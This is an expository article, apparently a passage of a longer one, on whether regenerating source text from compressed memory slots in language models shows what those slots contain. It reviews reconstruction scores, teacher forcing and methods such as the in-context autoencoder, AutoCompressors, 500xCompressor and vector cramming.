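# Whether regenerating the source text shows what a compressed memory slot contains

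## Memory slots and the question put to them

Context compression shortens a language model's input while trying to preserve its usefulness. Some methods delete or rewrite words. Others turn a passage into a small number of vectors (lists of numbers), which the model receives instead of the passage. These vectors have many names, including gist tokens, compression tokens and summary vectors. *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) calls them memory slots.

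A person cannot read a memory slot, so researchers commonly test what a set of slots contains by having the model regenerate the original passage from them and measuring how closely the result matches. A close match is a good sign for the compression, but what it proves about the slots' contents depends on how the model takes in text.

### Tokens, embeddings and attention

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word that might follow. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token is usually about a word. German takes more tokens per word, and the twelve words of one of Einstein's titles come to 27 tokens. To generate text, the model picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the end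 of the text and predicts again.

The model computes with numbers, so it first replaces each token with a vector, called the token's embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Ordinary text therefore enters the model only as rows of that table. Memory slots are possible because the layers above the table can process any vector of the right length, including vectors that are not in the table.

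A transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, may have from a dozen to about a hundred of these layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector at "it" has to take in information from the vector at "chicken". Attention does this by computing a weighted sum over the current position and all earlier ones.

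The weights come from a comparison. At every position, the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. For position i the layer compares its query with the key of each position j up to and including i. The formula that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in an earlier draft of the same textbook is

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer sums the value vectors using those weights. Keys thus settle where the information comes from, and values supply the information. Each layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices.

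Because a position draws only on itself and what came before it, the keys and values of past tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, holds a key and a value vector for each past token in each head of each layer. Researchers want to compress the cache because it gets large. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of ways to shrink such memory, reports that the cache for a hundred thousand tokens takes up more of the processor's memory than the model's own weights.

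### From 512 tokens to 128 slots

Ge and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 2,572-character passage that takes up 512 tokens or 128 memory slots.

A network called the compressor takes in the 512 tokens and puts out 128 vectors, each as long as an ordinary embedding. The passage has now done its work and can go. A second network, the reader, is the language model that will answer questions or carry out instructions. Its input would normally begin with the 512 embeddings of the passage. It begins with the 128 slots instead, and the embeddings of the user's question follow in the usual way. From there on nothing special happens: each layer computes keys and values at the 128 slot positions just as it would at word positions, and later tokens attend to them. The reader's cache holds 128 entries for the passage where it would have held 512. The compression ratio, source tokens divided by slots,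 is 4. (In this design the reader is an unmodified language model and the compressor a lightly adapted copy of it.)

*Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the general scheme, in which an encoder E maps a context C to a compact representation M = E(C), and the target model uses M in place of C. Under this definition, M can be a row of embedding-like vectors, as above, or a set of key and value vectors for every layer, which go straight into the target model's cache and skip the input stage. Both count as memory slots, though a slot of the second kind contains many more numbers.

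A ratio of 4 is low by current standards. *FlexComp* (2026) describes a single compressor that handles many ratios, up to 510 tokens per slot, so one vector can replace about a page of prose. The paper contrasts this soft compression with hard compression, which filters or rewrites the text. Hard compression usually reaches lower ratios, but its output is still text, so anyone can check it.

### Why the slots do not read as words

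The obvious way to inspect a slot is to find the word with the nearest embedding. With four tokens per slot, one might hope that the first slot holds the gist of the first four tokens, the second slot the gist of the next four, and so on.

Compressors usually make every slot depend on the entire passage and on the memory tokens before it, rather than dividing the passage among the slots, according to *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (2026). The first slot may therefore carry something from the last sentence. Nothing in this arrangement requires a slot to end up near a word, either. Liu and colleagues point out that compressors usually produce their slots from special tokens that start from random values and have no meaning of their own.

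More direct evidence comes from soft prompts, which are closely related to memory slots. They are vectors tuned to make a model perform a task, and they are placed before the input, where a written instruction might go. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports that soft prompts whose nearest words are irrelevant text work about as well as those whose nearest words describe the task, so the nearest words are a poor guide to what the vectors do. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) review further work in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, including a finding that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They also trained a separate model to put soft prompts into words, with partial success. When used as prompts, its descriptions kept an average of 32% of the original soft prompts' performance.

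An exception appears in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), where the learned vector that makes a model answer in French has "French" as its nearest word. But that vector began as the average of the word embeddings in its instruction, and it stayed close to that starting point. Another vector in the paper, which began at zero and which training kept away from the other vectors, ended up close to no particular word.

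Even a fixed set of codes would not guarantee that each code has one meaning. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) compresses text into symbols from a learned list, and the same symbols can decode to different text in different contexts.

So people rely on the reader model, which can use the slots even if nobody else can, to write out the passage from them. Many compressors are also trained on this task, which makes the test convenient. The reader needs only the slots and a signal to reproduce the text, and its output is ordinary language that people can compare with the source.

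### Two claims that one result seems to support

Suppose the reader regenerates the passage without a single error. Someone might draw either of two conclusions.

The *completeness claim* is that the slots keep everything in the source text. Ge and colleagues nearly make this claim when they infer from a very low reconstruction loss that their slots "retain almost all the information of the original context".

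The *exclusivity claim* is that, apart from the source text, the slots hold nothing that affects the reader. Anyone who concludes from the regenerated passage that they now know what the model is working from has assumed this, perhaps without noticing.

Suppose a receptionist takes a telephone message: "The appointment has moved to Tuesday at four." The caller also mentions that the dentist is about to retire. When you come in, she repeats the message word for word, so she has kept all of it. Later you ask her whether to book next year's check-up at the same practice, and she advises against it. Her memory of the message was complete, but exclusivity failed because she had also kept the news about the dentist. Her recital didn't reveal this because you had asked only for the message.

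With slots, too, a reconstruction shows what the reader does under one instruction, and slots that differ in other ways can produce the same text under that instruction. It is an empirical question whether trained compressors store anything in their slots beyond what the reader needs to reproduce the text.

The difference matters most where slots replace text as a model's lasting memory. *LatentPress* (2026) stores conversation histories and long documents as vectors that an unmodified model reads directly. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) notes that it is hard to determine which facts such a memory preserves. If an auditor wants to know what an assistant stores about a user, or whether its memory contains some instruction, a harmless-looking reconstruction can reassure them only if the exclusivity claim is true.

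### How to score a reconstruction

*Reconstruction fidelity* is how closely the regenerated text matches the source. Researchers measure it with several scores, some of which are also used to grade answers to questions. Suppose the source is the receptionist's eight-word message, each word is one token, and the reader writes "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" but gets the rest right.

| Score | Definition | Value here |
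|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | The average of −log P over the source tokens, where P is the probability the reader gives to the true token; lower is better | 0.25 bits per token, if "Tuesday" had probability 1/4 and every other word had probability 1 |
| BLEU | The geometric mean of the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the source, with a penalty for short output | 0.59 |
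| ROUGE-2 | The overlap in two-word sequences between output and source | 0.71 |
| Exact match | For answers, 1 if the output is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise; for long passages, sometimes the share of the text before the first error | 0, or 0.63 |
| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision (the share of output words that are in the source) and recall (the share of source words that are in the output) | 0.88 |

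One wrong word can give anything from 0 to 0.88 depending on the score used, so figures from different scores can't be compared. The name "exact match" also has two meanings. Ge and colleagues use it for the share of the passage that comes before the first error, so a 512-token passage with its first error at token 257 scores 0.5 even if everything after the error is right. Liu and colleagues use it in scoring short answers to questions, where it usually means all or nothing. None of the scores weights words by importance, so a reader that gets the day wrong can still score 0.88, even though the day was the point of the message.

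The scores also depend on how the reader produces its predictions. Under *teacher forcing* the reader predicts each token while it has the true preceding tokens in front of it, whatever it predicted earlier. Jurafsky and Martin describe a parlour version, the Shannon game, named after the founder of information theory. One player guesses a hidden text word by word, and after each guess the other player reveals the right word before the next guess. For a source text w₁ … w_L, cross-entropy under teacher forcing is

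−(1/L) Σ log P(wᵢ | slots, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

and the true words appear on both sides of the bar.

Under *greedy decoding* the reader gets no such help. At each step it takes its most probable token and continues from its own output. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, notes that the procedure is deterministic, so the same slots and the same reader always give the same text. If ŵ stands for a token the reader has chosen itself, then

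ŵᵢ = the token w with the highest P(w | slots, ŵ₁ … ŵᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a reader guesses "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" in the receptionist's message. With teacher forcing, it gets one token wrong and is then given the correct "Tuesday", so "at" and "four" are no harder to predict than before. With greedy decoding, it has to continue from "Thursday". It may recover, as in the table, or it may write "Thursday morning" and get the time wrong too. In a passage of several hundred tokens, one early mistake can lead to errors throughout the rest.

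Teacher forcing gives the reader the true preceding words, which make many tokens easy to predict even without the slots. BLEU and ROUGE-2 require a finished text, which in reconstruction tests is generally one the reader generated without teacher forcing. Token accuracy, the share of tokens the reader gets right, can be measured with or without teacher forcing, and the two results can differ greatly for the same slots.

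## How compressors learn to write slots

A compressor learns by repeated correction to write slots that the reader can use. It writes slots for a passage, the reader uses them to predict some text, and an algorithm adjusts the trainable weights slightly to raise the probability the reader gives that text. After many thousands of rounds, the slots are good for predicting the kind of text the researchers chose. Methods differ in the kind of text the reader predicts, which weights are trainable, and the form of the slots.

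The papers write their losses in different ways, but one expression, a general form of the teacher-forced cross-entropy, covers all of them:

Loss(y | M, x) = −Σ log P(yᵢ | M, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

M is the set of slots, y is the text to predict, and x is anything that comes between them in the reader's input, such as a question. Minimising this loss is the autoencoding objective if y is the source text w, and the continuation objective if y is the text that follows w in the document.

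Many methods freeze the reader, meaning its weights don't change during training. The corrections still pass backwards through the reader to the slots, so the slots become fitted to that reader and might be useless to another model.

### The in-context autoencoder

Ge and colleagues make their compressor from the reader, a version of Llama, by keeping the original weights and adding LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters to the query and value matrices. Each adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product the model adds to one of those large weight matrices, and training changes only these thin matrices. The adapters enlarge the model by about 1%.

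The compressor receives the passage, followed by 128 memory tokens whose embeddings are also learned. Because the memory tokens come last, they can draw on the whole passage. The compressor's output vectors at their positions are the slots. The frozen reader receives the slots, followed by a special token that signals the copying task, and has to predict the passage.

Copying is only part of the pretraining. The full loss is

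λ · Loss(w | M, a) + (1 − λ) · Loss(v | M)

where a is the special token, v is the text that follows the passage in the original document, and λ sets the balance. Values of λ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. Ge and colleagues added the continuation term because they expected that a compressor trained only to support copying would overfit to that simple task and generalise poorly.

The 2023 reconstruction scores come from this stage. With Llama-7b as the reader and 128 slots, the overall loss was below 0.05, which means a typical probability of at least 95% for each true token, assuming natural logarithms. BLEU and exact match were both near 100% for passages of up to about 300 tokens, and both fell beyond 400. At 500 tokens, the median BLEU was still above 98%, but the median exact match was a little under 60%, so a typical copy matched the source word for word for roughly the first 300 tokens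 before its first error.

The paper prints in full one imperfect copy of an abstract about in-context learning. Some of its errors are slight, such as "large pretrained model" for "large pretrained language model", and Ge and colleagues liken them to the slips people make when they memorise a text. That comparison seems generous for other errors, such as the one in the abstract's main finding. The abstract reports that in-context learning behaves similarly to explicit finetuning, but in the copy it "behaves like us to the same extent".

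Copies of long passages became much worse with 64 or 32 slots, and Ge and colleagues concluded that compressing by more than a factor of 4 was hard. A stronger reader reduced the loss at 512 tokens, from 0.017 with Llama-7b to 0.004 with Llama-2-13b.

The continuation term allows a second check on the same slots. Even where copying is nearly perfect, the reader predicts the text that follows slightly less well from the slots than from the original text. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, and lower is better. With 128 tokens of real text before it, the reader had a perplexity of 9.99 on the text that followed. With 128 slots in place of those tokens, which is no compression, it was 10.15. At 512 tokens the gap was wider, with a perplexity of 9.01 for the text and 9.50 for the slots. These differences are small, but they count against a strong reading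 of the completeness claim. Either the slots had lost information that the copying score did not register, or the reader could not use the information as well in that form.

After pretraining comes instruction tuning, with the loss

Loss(r | M, p)

where p is a prompt about the passage and r is the desired response. GPT-4 wrote the prompts and responses for 20,000 texts, 15 to a text, and about 240,000 examples went into training. The compressor never receives the prompt, so its slots have to serve whatever anyone may ask.

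This last stage matters for the exclusivity claim because the reader stays frozen, so anything that tuning changes about the responses has to reach the reader through the slots. Llama-7b had no training in following instructions, but with tuned slots in front of it, it won or tied against Alpaca, a version of Llama with such training, on 73% of the test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. It seems likely that the tuned slots convey something like "answer the prompt helpfully" along with the passage. However, Ge and colleagues did not run plain Llama-7b on the original text, so we can't tell how well it would have done without the slots. The copying scores above were also measured before tuning changed the compressor's weights, so they don't directly measure the slots used to answer prompts.

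Ge and colleagues also tested how much each pretraining objective contributes by training versions only on copying or only on continuation. They tuned them on the same instructions and had GPT-4 compare the responses. The version pretrained on both objectives beat the copying-only version by 36% to 29% and the continuation-only version by 35% to 25%, with ties in the remaining cases. It beat a version with no pretraining by 60% to 10%. So pretraining helped a great deal, but a compressor pretrained without copying still performed fairly close to one pretrained on both objectives.

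### AutoCompressors

*Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoCompressors, language models that process a long document in segments and pass slots, called summary vectors, from each segment to the later ones. AutoCompressors are never trained to copy the source text.

The model reads the first segment followed by 50 summary tokens, and its outputs at those tokens are the first 50 slots. It then reads the second segment with these slots in front and produces 50 more. The third segment has 100 slots in front of it, the fourth has 150, and so on. A full segment of 2,048 tokens becomes 50 slots, a compression ratio of about 40. During training, segment lengths vary at random between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, which makes the model better at compressing short passages.

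A single network both compresses the text and reads the slots. Training updates all of its weights in the experiments with OPT, an older family of open models, but only a LoRA adapter and the summary-token embeddings in those with Llama-2-7B. Either way, the model that reads the slots has been modified and has learned to use this kind of slot.

If Sᵢ is the i-th segment, Mᵢ the slots that the model writes after reading it, and N the number of tokens in the document, the loss is

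(1/N) · Σᵢ Loss(Sᵢ | M₁ … Mᵢ₋₁)

The slots Mᵢ appear only in the terms for segments after the i-th, and no term trains the model to regenerate Sᵢ from Mᵢ. AutoCompressors therefore learn to predict later text rather than to reproduce their source. Training comes closest to rewarding copying when a document repeats itself, because a name from segment 1 that returns in segment 2 is easier to predict if the slots contain it.

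To save memory, Chevalier and colleagues stop passing gradients back after two compression steps, assuming that the slots should keep whatever helps predict the next segment. Training therefore does little to directly teach the compressor to keep a detail that matters only ten segments later.

One experiment tested what the slots carry by compressing the first 300 tokens of various documents and examining the next 100. The measure was each of those tokens' probability with the slots divided by its probability without them. The tokens that gained most were often names, dates and places from the compressed text, but some did not occur there and only belonged to the same kind of writing. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that both kinds occur but not how often. They suggest that these slots hold specific facts as well as general information about what kind of text is likely to follow.

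The slots lack much of the source information that would help even with the training objective, predicting later text. On the Llama-2 model's test documents, perplexity was 5.40 with no earlier context. Slots for 6,144 earlier tokens lowered it to 5.07, while a comparison model that could attend to those tokens directly reached 4.76. The slots thus gave about half the improvement that direct attention did. Among OPT models with 20, 50, 70 or 100 summary tokens, the one with 50 did best, so adding slots beyond 50 didn't help. Chevalier and colleagues suspect that the training signal is weak, because a good language model can already predict most of a segment from the segment's own earlier words.

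If an AutoCompressor failed the reconstruction test, the failure would be hard to interpret. The slots might lack the wording of the source, or they might contain it in a form that the reader has never learned to write out. Ge and colleagues met a milder version of this problem. Their reader could regenerate a passage from one set of slots, but placing several sets side by side "did not work initially" because no such arrangement had occurred in training. A modest number of examples fixed it. A fair test of an AutoCompressor would require first training it, or a separate decoder, to regenerate text from its slots, and the score would then depend partly on how well that training went.

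Regenerating a segment perfectly from its slots would not show that the slots contain only that segment. The model reads segment 3 with the slots for segments 1 and 2 already in its context, so the slots it writes for segment 3 can also carry material from the first two.

### 500xCompressor

*500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) returns to copying and changes the form of the slot. The compressor is again a language model with a LoRA adapter, this time LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and the reader is the same model without the adapter. The compressor takes in the passage followed by as few as one compression token. Its slots are the key and value vectors it computes at each compression token in every layer, whereas the in-context autoencoder uses output vectors.

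An output vector of LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, while the keys and values for one position across all 32 layers have 65,536, sixteen times as many. If a slot enters as an embedding, the frozen reader computes its keys and values, and it can compute only those that some embedding produces. Keys and values that come directly from the compressor are not limited in this way.

Training has two stages, with these losses:

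Loss(w | M, b), then Loss(r | M, q)

The first term is for regeneration, where b is the ordinary token that marks the beginning of a text. (The in-context autoencoder instead trains a new token for this purpose.) The second term is for question answering, where q is a question and r is its answer. There is no continuation term.

The first stage used about 2.4 million abstracts of scientific papers from before July 2023. For the second, a larger Llama model wrote about 250,000 questions whose answers appear word for word in the abstracts. The test abstracts date from 2024, after LLaMA-3's training data ends, so the reader could not have recalled them from its own training. As Li and colleagues note, the reader also cannot store new information, since its weights never change. The compressor's adapter does change, though, and may well learn how abstracts are usually written. Correct stock phrases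 in a regenerated abstract may therefore come partly from what the compressor and reader have learned about abstracts in general.

With the same number of slots, 500xCompressor regenerates text better than the in-context autoencoder, and Li and colleagues conclude that keys and values preserve more information than embeddings do. But each 500xCompressor slot is sixteen times the size of an in-context autoencoder slot, so the comparison doesn't show whether keys and values are a better format or just a larger one.

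*DODO* (Qin, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) also keeps vectors from every layer, but it adds no memory tokens. A small network scores the tokens of the passage and keeps the vectors of the highest-scoring ones, which are mostly punctuation marks and conjunctions. At 20 tokens per slot, its copies of the passage reached a BLEU score of 98%. The reader has its own trainable adapter and learned together with the compressor, so the high score reflects both.

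Li and colleagues also address exclusivity. They write that soft prompts hold only an instruction for a task, while the slots in their own method and in the in-context autoencoder hold the details of the passage "in addition to the instruction". This follows from the training, because in the question-answering stage the reader receives only slots and a question, with no written instruction to answer briefly in the words of the passage. If the reader comes to answer this way, the slots must be what prompts it.

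### Cramming

All of these compressors have to cope with any text in a single pass. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, drop that requirement to find out how much text a slot can yield at best. They use no compressor. For each text they start from a random vector m, place it in front of the text in a frozen model's input, and adjust the vector itself:

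m* = the vector m with the lowest Loss(w | m)

The search takes up to 5,000 steps and stops early if the model predicts every token correctly. This takes between a few seconds and 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The result is one vector that works for one text, so each new text requires a new search. Repeating the search on the same text from a different random start usually produces a quite different vector.

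Kuratov and colleagues tested a series of lengths, with 50 passages from old books at each, and recorded the longest at which the model, given a single vector, still predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing. For Llama-3.1-8B this was 1,568 tokens, and the next length they tried was 2,048. The longest such length was 1,024 tokens for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 512 for the 1-billion-parameter one, and 80 for Pythia-160M. With 16 vectors, the 1-billion-parameter Llama could reproduce 7,168 tokens.

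Ge and colleagues got four tokens per slot from the same kind of vector. A single embedding-sized vector can evidently hold far more, so the reader's ability to unpack a slot did not limit their compressor. The obvious explanation is that cramming corrects the vector thousands of times for one text, while a compressor has to encode a new text in one attempt.

But cramming also shows that reconstruction may require little of a vector. The loss measures only how well the vector makes this model produce this text. The search doesn't favour vectors that represent the text's meaning or support questions about it, and crammed vectors interfere with other tasks.

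The 99% threshold has a weakness as well. In 1,568 tokens it permits about fifteen errors. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the errors tend to fall on the first two tokens, where they do the most damage under greedy decoding. They therefore changed the procedure:

1. Search for a vector from which the model predicts the first token of the text correctly.
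2. Add the next token to the target and continue the search from the vector just found, until the model predicts every token in the target correctly.
3. Repeat step 2 until the search fails. The limit is 1,000 steps for each new token and 10,000 steps for the whole text.

A vector that gives 100% token accuracy under teacher forcing also makes the model write out the text unaided under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so its first token is correct. Its second prediction then has the same input as under teacher forcing, so it is correct too, and the same holds through the last token.

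The stricter rule shortens the text a vector can store, but only modestly. For Llama-3.1-8B the average was 1,438 tokens, with a standard deviation of 380. An appendix to the paper gives 1,064 for the same model, possibly because some of the appendix experiments used 10 texts where the main ones used 50. Neither figure is a hard limit on what a vector can hold, because the point at which progressive cramming fails depends on the search method as well as the model. When Tarasov and colleagues instead adjusted 256 coordinates and a learned map from them to the full vector, the average rose to 1,697 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 335 to 957 for the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B.

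The table compares the methods. Its last column lists what each method uses, besides the text, to make a slot after any training of the compressor is over.

| Method | Objective | Trained weights | Form of slot | Other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context autoencoder | Regenerate the source and predict what follows; then respond to prompts | Adapter and memory-token embeddings in the compressor | Output vector, used like a word embedding | Memory tokens |
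| AutoCompressor | Predict later segments | The whole model (OPT), or an adapter and summary-token embeddings (Llama-2) | Output vector, used like a word embedding | Summary tokens and the slots of all earlier segments |
| 500xCompressor | Regenerate the source; then answer questions | Adapter in the compressor | Key and value vectors for every layer | Compression tokens |
| Cramming | Regenerate one text, 99% correct under teacher forcing | None; the search adjusts the slot itself | Input vector | A random starting vector and the reader's errors on the text |
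| Progressive cramming | Regenerate one text, 100% correct | None; the search adjusts the slot itself | Input vector | The vector for the text minus its last token, and the reader's errors on the text |

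## What a reconstruction score measures

A reconstruction score depends on more than the slots. The completeness claim is only about the slots, so a high score supports it only to the extent that the score is due to them.

### Words the reader could have guessed

A language model can predict much of an ordinary text from the words so far, and a slot has to supply only the rest. Kuratov and colleagues measure this contribution as *information gain*, the reader's total cross-entropy on the text without the slot minus its total cross-entropy with the slot. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits:

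information gain = −Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) − (−Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | slots, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

A token to which the reader gives probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token with probability 1/4 costs two, and a token with probability 1 costs nothing. Here is the receptionist's message again, with invented probabilities:

| Word | P without slot | Bits | P with slot | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
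| appointment | 1/1024 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| has | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| moved | 1/16 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| to | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| at | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| four | 1/16 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 28 | | 2 |

The information gain is 28 − 2 = 26 bits. "Appointment" accounts for ten of those bits, and "to" and "at" account for one each. Token accuracy counts all eight words equally. Under teacher forcing, a reader with no slot would probably get "to" and "at" right and score 25%.

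Kuratov and colleagues measured the gain from single crammed vectors, each fitted to one text by a search. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was about 4,870 bits on passages from books and about 4,540 bits on random sequences of dictionary words. Although the gains were similar, the longest book passages that met the 99% standard had 1,568 tokens, while the longest random sequences had 792. The book passages could be twice as long because Llama could already predict much of how English sentences continue.

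That knowledge does not seem to be memory of the particular books. The same model again reproduced 1,568 tokens, with a gain of about 4,770 bits, on fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, too late for the models' training data. Kuratov and colleagues conclude that each model has a roughly fixed capacity in bits. If a text's total cross-entropy without the vector is below that capacity, the model can reproduce the text. For texts above it, the vector lowers the cross-entropy by about the same amount each time, and errors remain. So two vectors can contribute equally even if one produces a perfect copy of a page from a novel and the other a failed copy of an equally long random sequence.

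Pythia-1.4B, an older model, was an exception to this regularity, with a gain of about 790 bits on books and 1,110 on random words. The random sequences were also partly predictable, because many dictionary words consist of several tokens and the first token of a word makes the rest easier to predict. The gain depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so it cannot be compared between models with different vocabularies.

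With a trained compressor, the kind of text matters far more. Ge and colleagues tested their in-context autoencoder on three kinds of 512-token text, each compressed into 128 slots. BLEU was 99.3 out of 100 on normal text and 0.2 on completely random text. The third kind was normal text with every token replaced by the next one in the model's vocabulary list. The result looks like gibberish, and BLEU was only 3.5, even though the replacement loses no information, since anyone with the list could undo it.

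Slots can hold information about a text even when its reconstruction scores a BLEU of only 0.2. The loss on the random text was 4.55 per token, or a typical probability of about 1 in 95 for each true token, assuming natural logarithms. Ge and colleagues do not say how they drew the random tokens. If they drew them uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000, a reader without slots could do no better on average than 1 in 32,000. Even a reader given the exact 512 tokens, but not their order, would reach only about 1 in 512. On that assumption, the slots supplied about 8 bits per token, more than twice what normal text requires. The copy was still useless, and its BLEU was low because BLEU does not measure approximate information about which tokens come where.

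On normal text, the reader and the compressor can fill gaps with plausible wording, and some reconstruction errors show this. Ge and colleagues print an abstract with its reconstruction, in which "The results prove" became "The experimental evidence proves" and "future model designing" became "future modeling tasks". The phrase "experimental evidence" appears nowhere in the original, but it is typical of abstracts. If the original had used it, the same guess would have counted as a correct reconstruction.

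Information gain also helps in judging the claim that the slots retain "almost all the information" in the source. With Llama-7b, the loss at 512 tokens was 0.017 per token, or about 13 bits for the whole passage. Without slots, the reader's perplexity on such text is about 9, which implies a total of more than 1,600 bits. The slots therefore supplied over 99% of the missing information, and the claim holds up well as a statement about quantity. But 13 bits is enough to lose a word like "appointment", and a bit count, like BLEU, does not show which word was lost.

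### How much depends on the reader

Tarasov and colleagues varied the reader by cutting Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers. They gave each shortened model a little extra training to repair the cut, and compressed each text into a single vector for it to reconstruct. A vector could store 97 tokens for the one-layer version, 184 for two layers and 400 for four, compared with 1,438 for the full 32-layer model. Since the vector was always the same length, the differences came from the reader's ability to unpack it.

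More layers did not always help. The first eight layers of SmolLM2-1.7B could recover 455 tokens, while the whole model could recover only 335. The whole model had not received the extra training, which may explain the difference.

Trained compressors depend on the reader too. In *Data Distribution Matters*, Lv, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch so that they would know exactly what data went into each. They trained one model with 500 million parameters only on web pages, and another of the same size on one part web pages to five parts scientific papers, code and mathematics. They then paired the models as compressor and reader, as in the in-context autoencoder, trained each compressor to work with its frozen reader, and tested the pairs on web text at a compression ratio of 4.

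When both models were trained only on web pages, BLEU was 42. It fell to 35 when the science-and-code model was the compressor, and to 27 when that model was the reader. When the reader was trained only on random strings of letters and punctuation, all scores fell almost to zero, and it produced random strings instead of copies. A score from that pair doesn't show how much of a passage the compressor could have preserved for a better reader.

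Lv and colleagues conclude that the reader's background matters more than the compressor's and that a larger reader helps more than a larger compressor. Some of their own results conflict with this. In an experiment with two published Qwen models, one general and one specialised in code, BLEU was 80 when the general model filled both roles, 72 when the code model was the reader and 65 when the code model was the compressor, so the compressor's background mattered more. On test text drawn mostly from science and code, enlarging a web-trained reader from 500 million to a billion parameters lowered BLEU from 13 to 8. The score seems best treated as a measure of the compressor and reader together, and which of them limits it varies.

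This may also explain an apparent conflict with the cramming results. Kuratov and colleagues found that whether a vector can store a text depends on how hard the text is for the reader to predict. Lv and colleagues found no clear relationship between reconstruction quality and the reader's difficulty with the text, but quality clearly fell as the compressor's difficulty rose. Cramming has no compressor, so only the reader can be the bottleneck. When a compressor has to write the slots in one pass, it may encode a text badly if it predicts that text poorly, before the reader is involved.

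### What teacher forcing hides

Tarasov and colleagues repeated the original cramming procedure on 50 book passages, then had the models write out the texts unaided. On passages of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.1% accuracy under teacher forcing but reproduced 0.4% of the text under greedy decoding. For the smaller Llama models, the figures were 99.0% and 0.2%.

Greedy decoding failed because of errors at the start of the text. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the first two tokens were wrong in all 50 texts, even under teacher forcing, so greedy decoding started from two wrong tokens and never recovered. The search tends to leave these errors until last, perhaps because the true preceding words help least at the start of a text. Giving the first two tokens three times the weight in the search reduced first-token errors to 28% of texts, but the second token was still wrong in 96%,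 and the model reproduced only 1.5% of the text.

Even accuracy much closer to perfect can be misleading. In another run with the same model and text length, teacher-forced accuracy averaged 99.96%, or less than one wrong token per text, but greedy reproduction averaged 40%. The spread was so wide that most texts must have come out either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong, so the share of texts that the model copied without error would have been more informative than the average.

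Even when every token is correct under teacher forcing, greedy decoding can still produce a wrong one, because in practice the model doesn't compute exactly the same probabilities in both settings. If it did, each greedy prediction would be correct and would give the next one the right input. Teacher forcing processes the whole text at once, while greedy decoding processes a text that grows by one token at a time. The software adds up the numbers in a different order depending on the length of the text, so the rounding differs slightly. Progressive cramming stops as soon as the right token is barely more probable than the next most likely one, so a difference in the last decimal places can reverse their order.

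Whether a vector counts as containing its text can depend on the order in which a processor adds up numbers. Tarasov and colleagues report in an appendix that, for this reason, vectors with 100% teacher-forced accuracy gave only about 70% under ordinary greedy decoding (68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.5% for Pythia-1.4B). The main text gives 100% for both. Making greedy decoding perform its calculations exactly as in training restored most of the lost tokens. They also propose continuing the search until the right token leads by a clear margin. With the largest margin they tried, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 97% of the text, but the average length fell from 1,438 to 1,251 tokens. A stricter version of the search reached 100% at 588 tokens.

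A near-zero greedy score does not mean that a vector was nearly empty. Given the right beginning, the model used these vectors to predict the right token about 99% of the time, and someone who supplied the first few words would presumably recover a fair part of the text. Some slots also do well without this help. Ge and colleagues computed their BLEU scores on generated copies, which were nearly perfect for passages of up to about 300 tokens.

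### Near-perfect copies with changed facts

A copy that the reader writes unaided can score well and still get the key point wrong. *When Less is More* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage about the blue-banded bee, which shakes pollen loose from flowers. In the copy from a large compressor, the insect is a honey bee, and the flower shakes its pollen onto the bee. The copy from a much smaller compressor has only slight changes in wording.

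Guo and colleagues tested whether such errors become more common as compressors grow. They trained compressors from nine language models, five from the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and four from Llama 3.2 (1 to 90 billion). They used compression ratios of 4, 16 and 64 for each model, giving 27 set-ups in which 256-token segments of web text became 64, 16 or 4 slots. Each compressor learned to support both copying and predicting what came next. The reader in the main experiments was always the same frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

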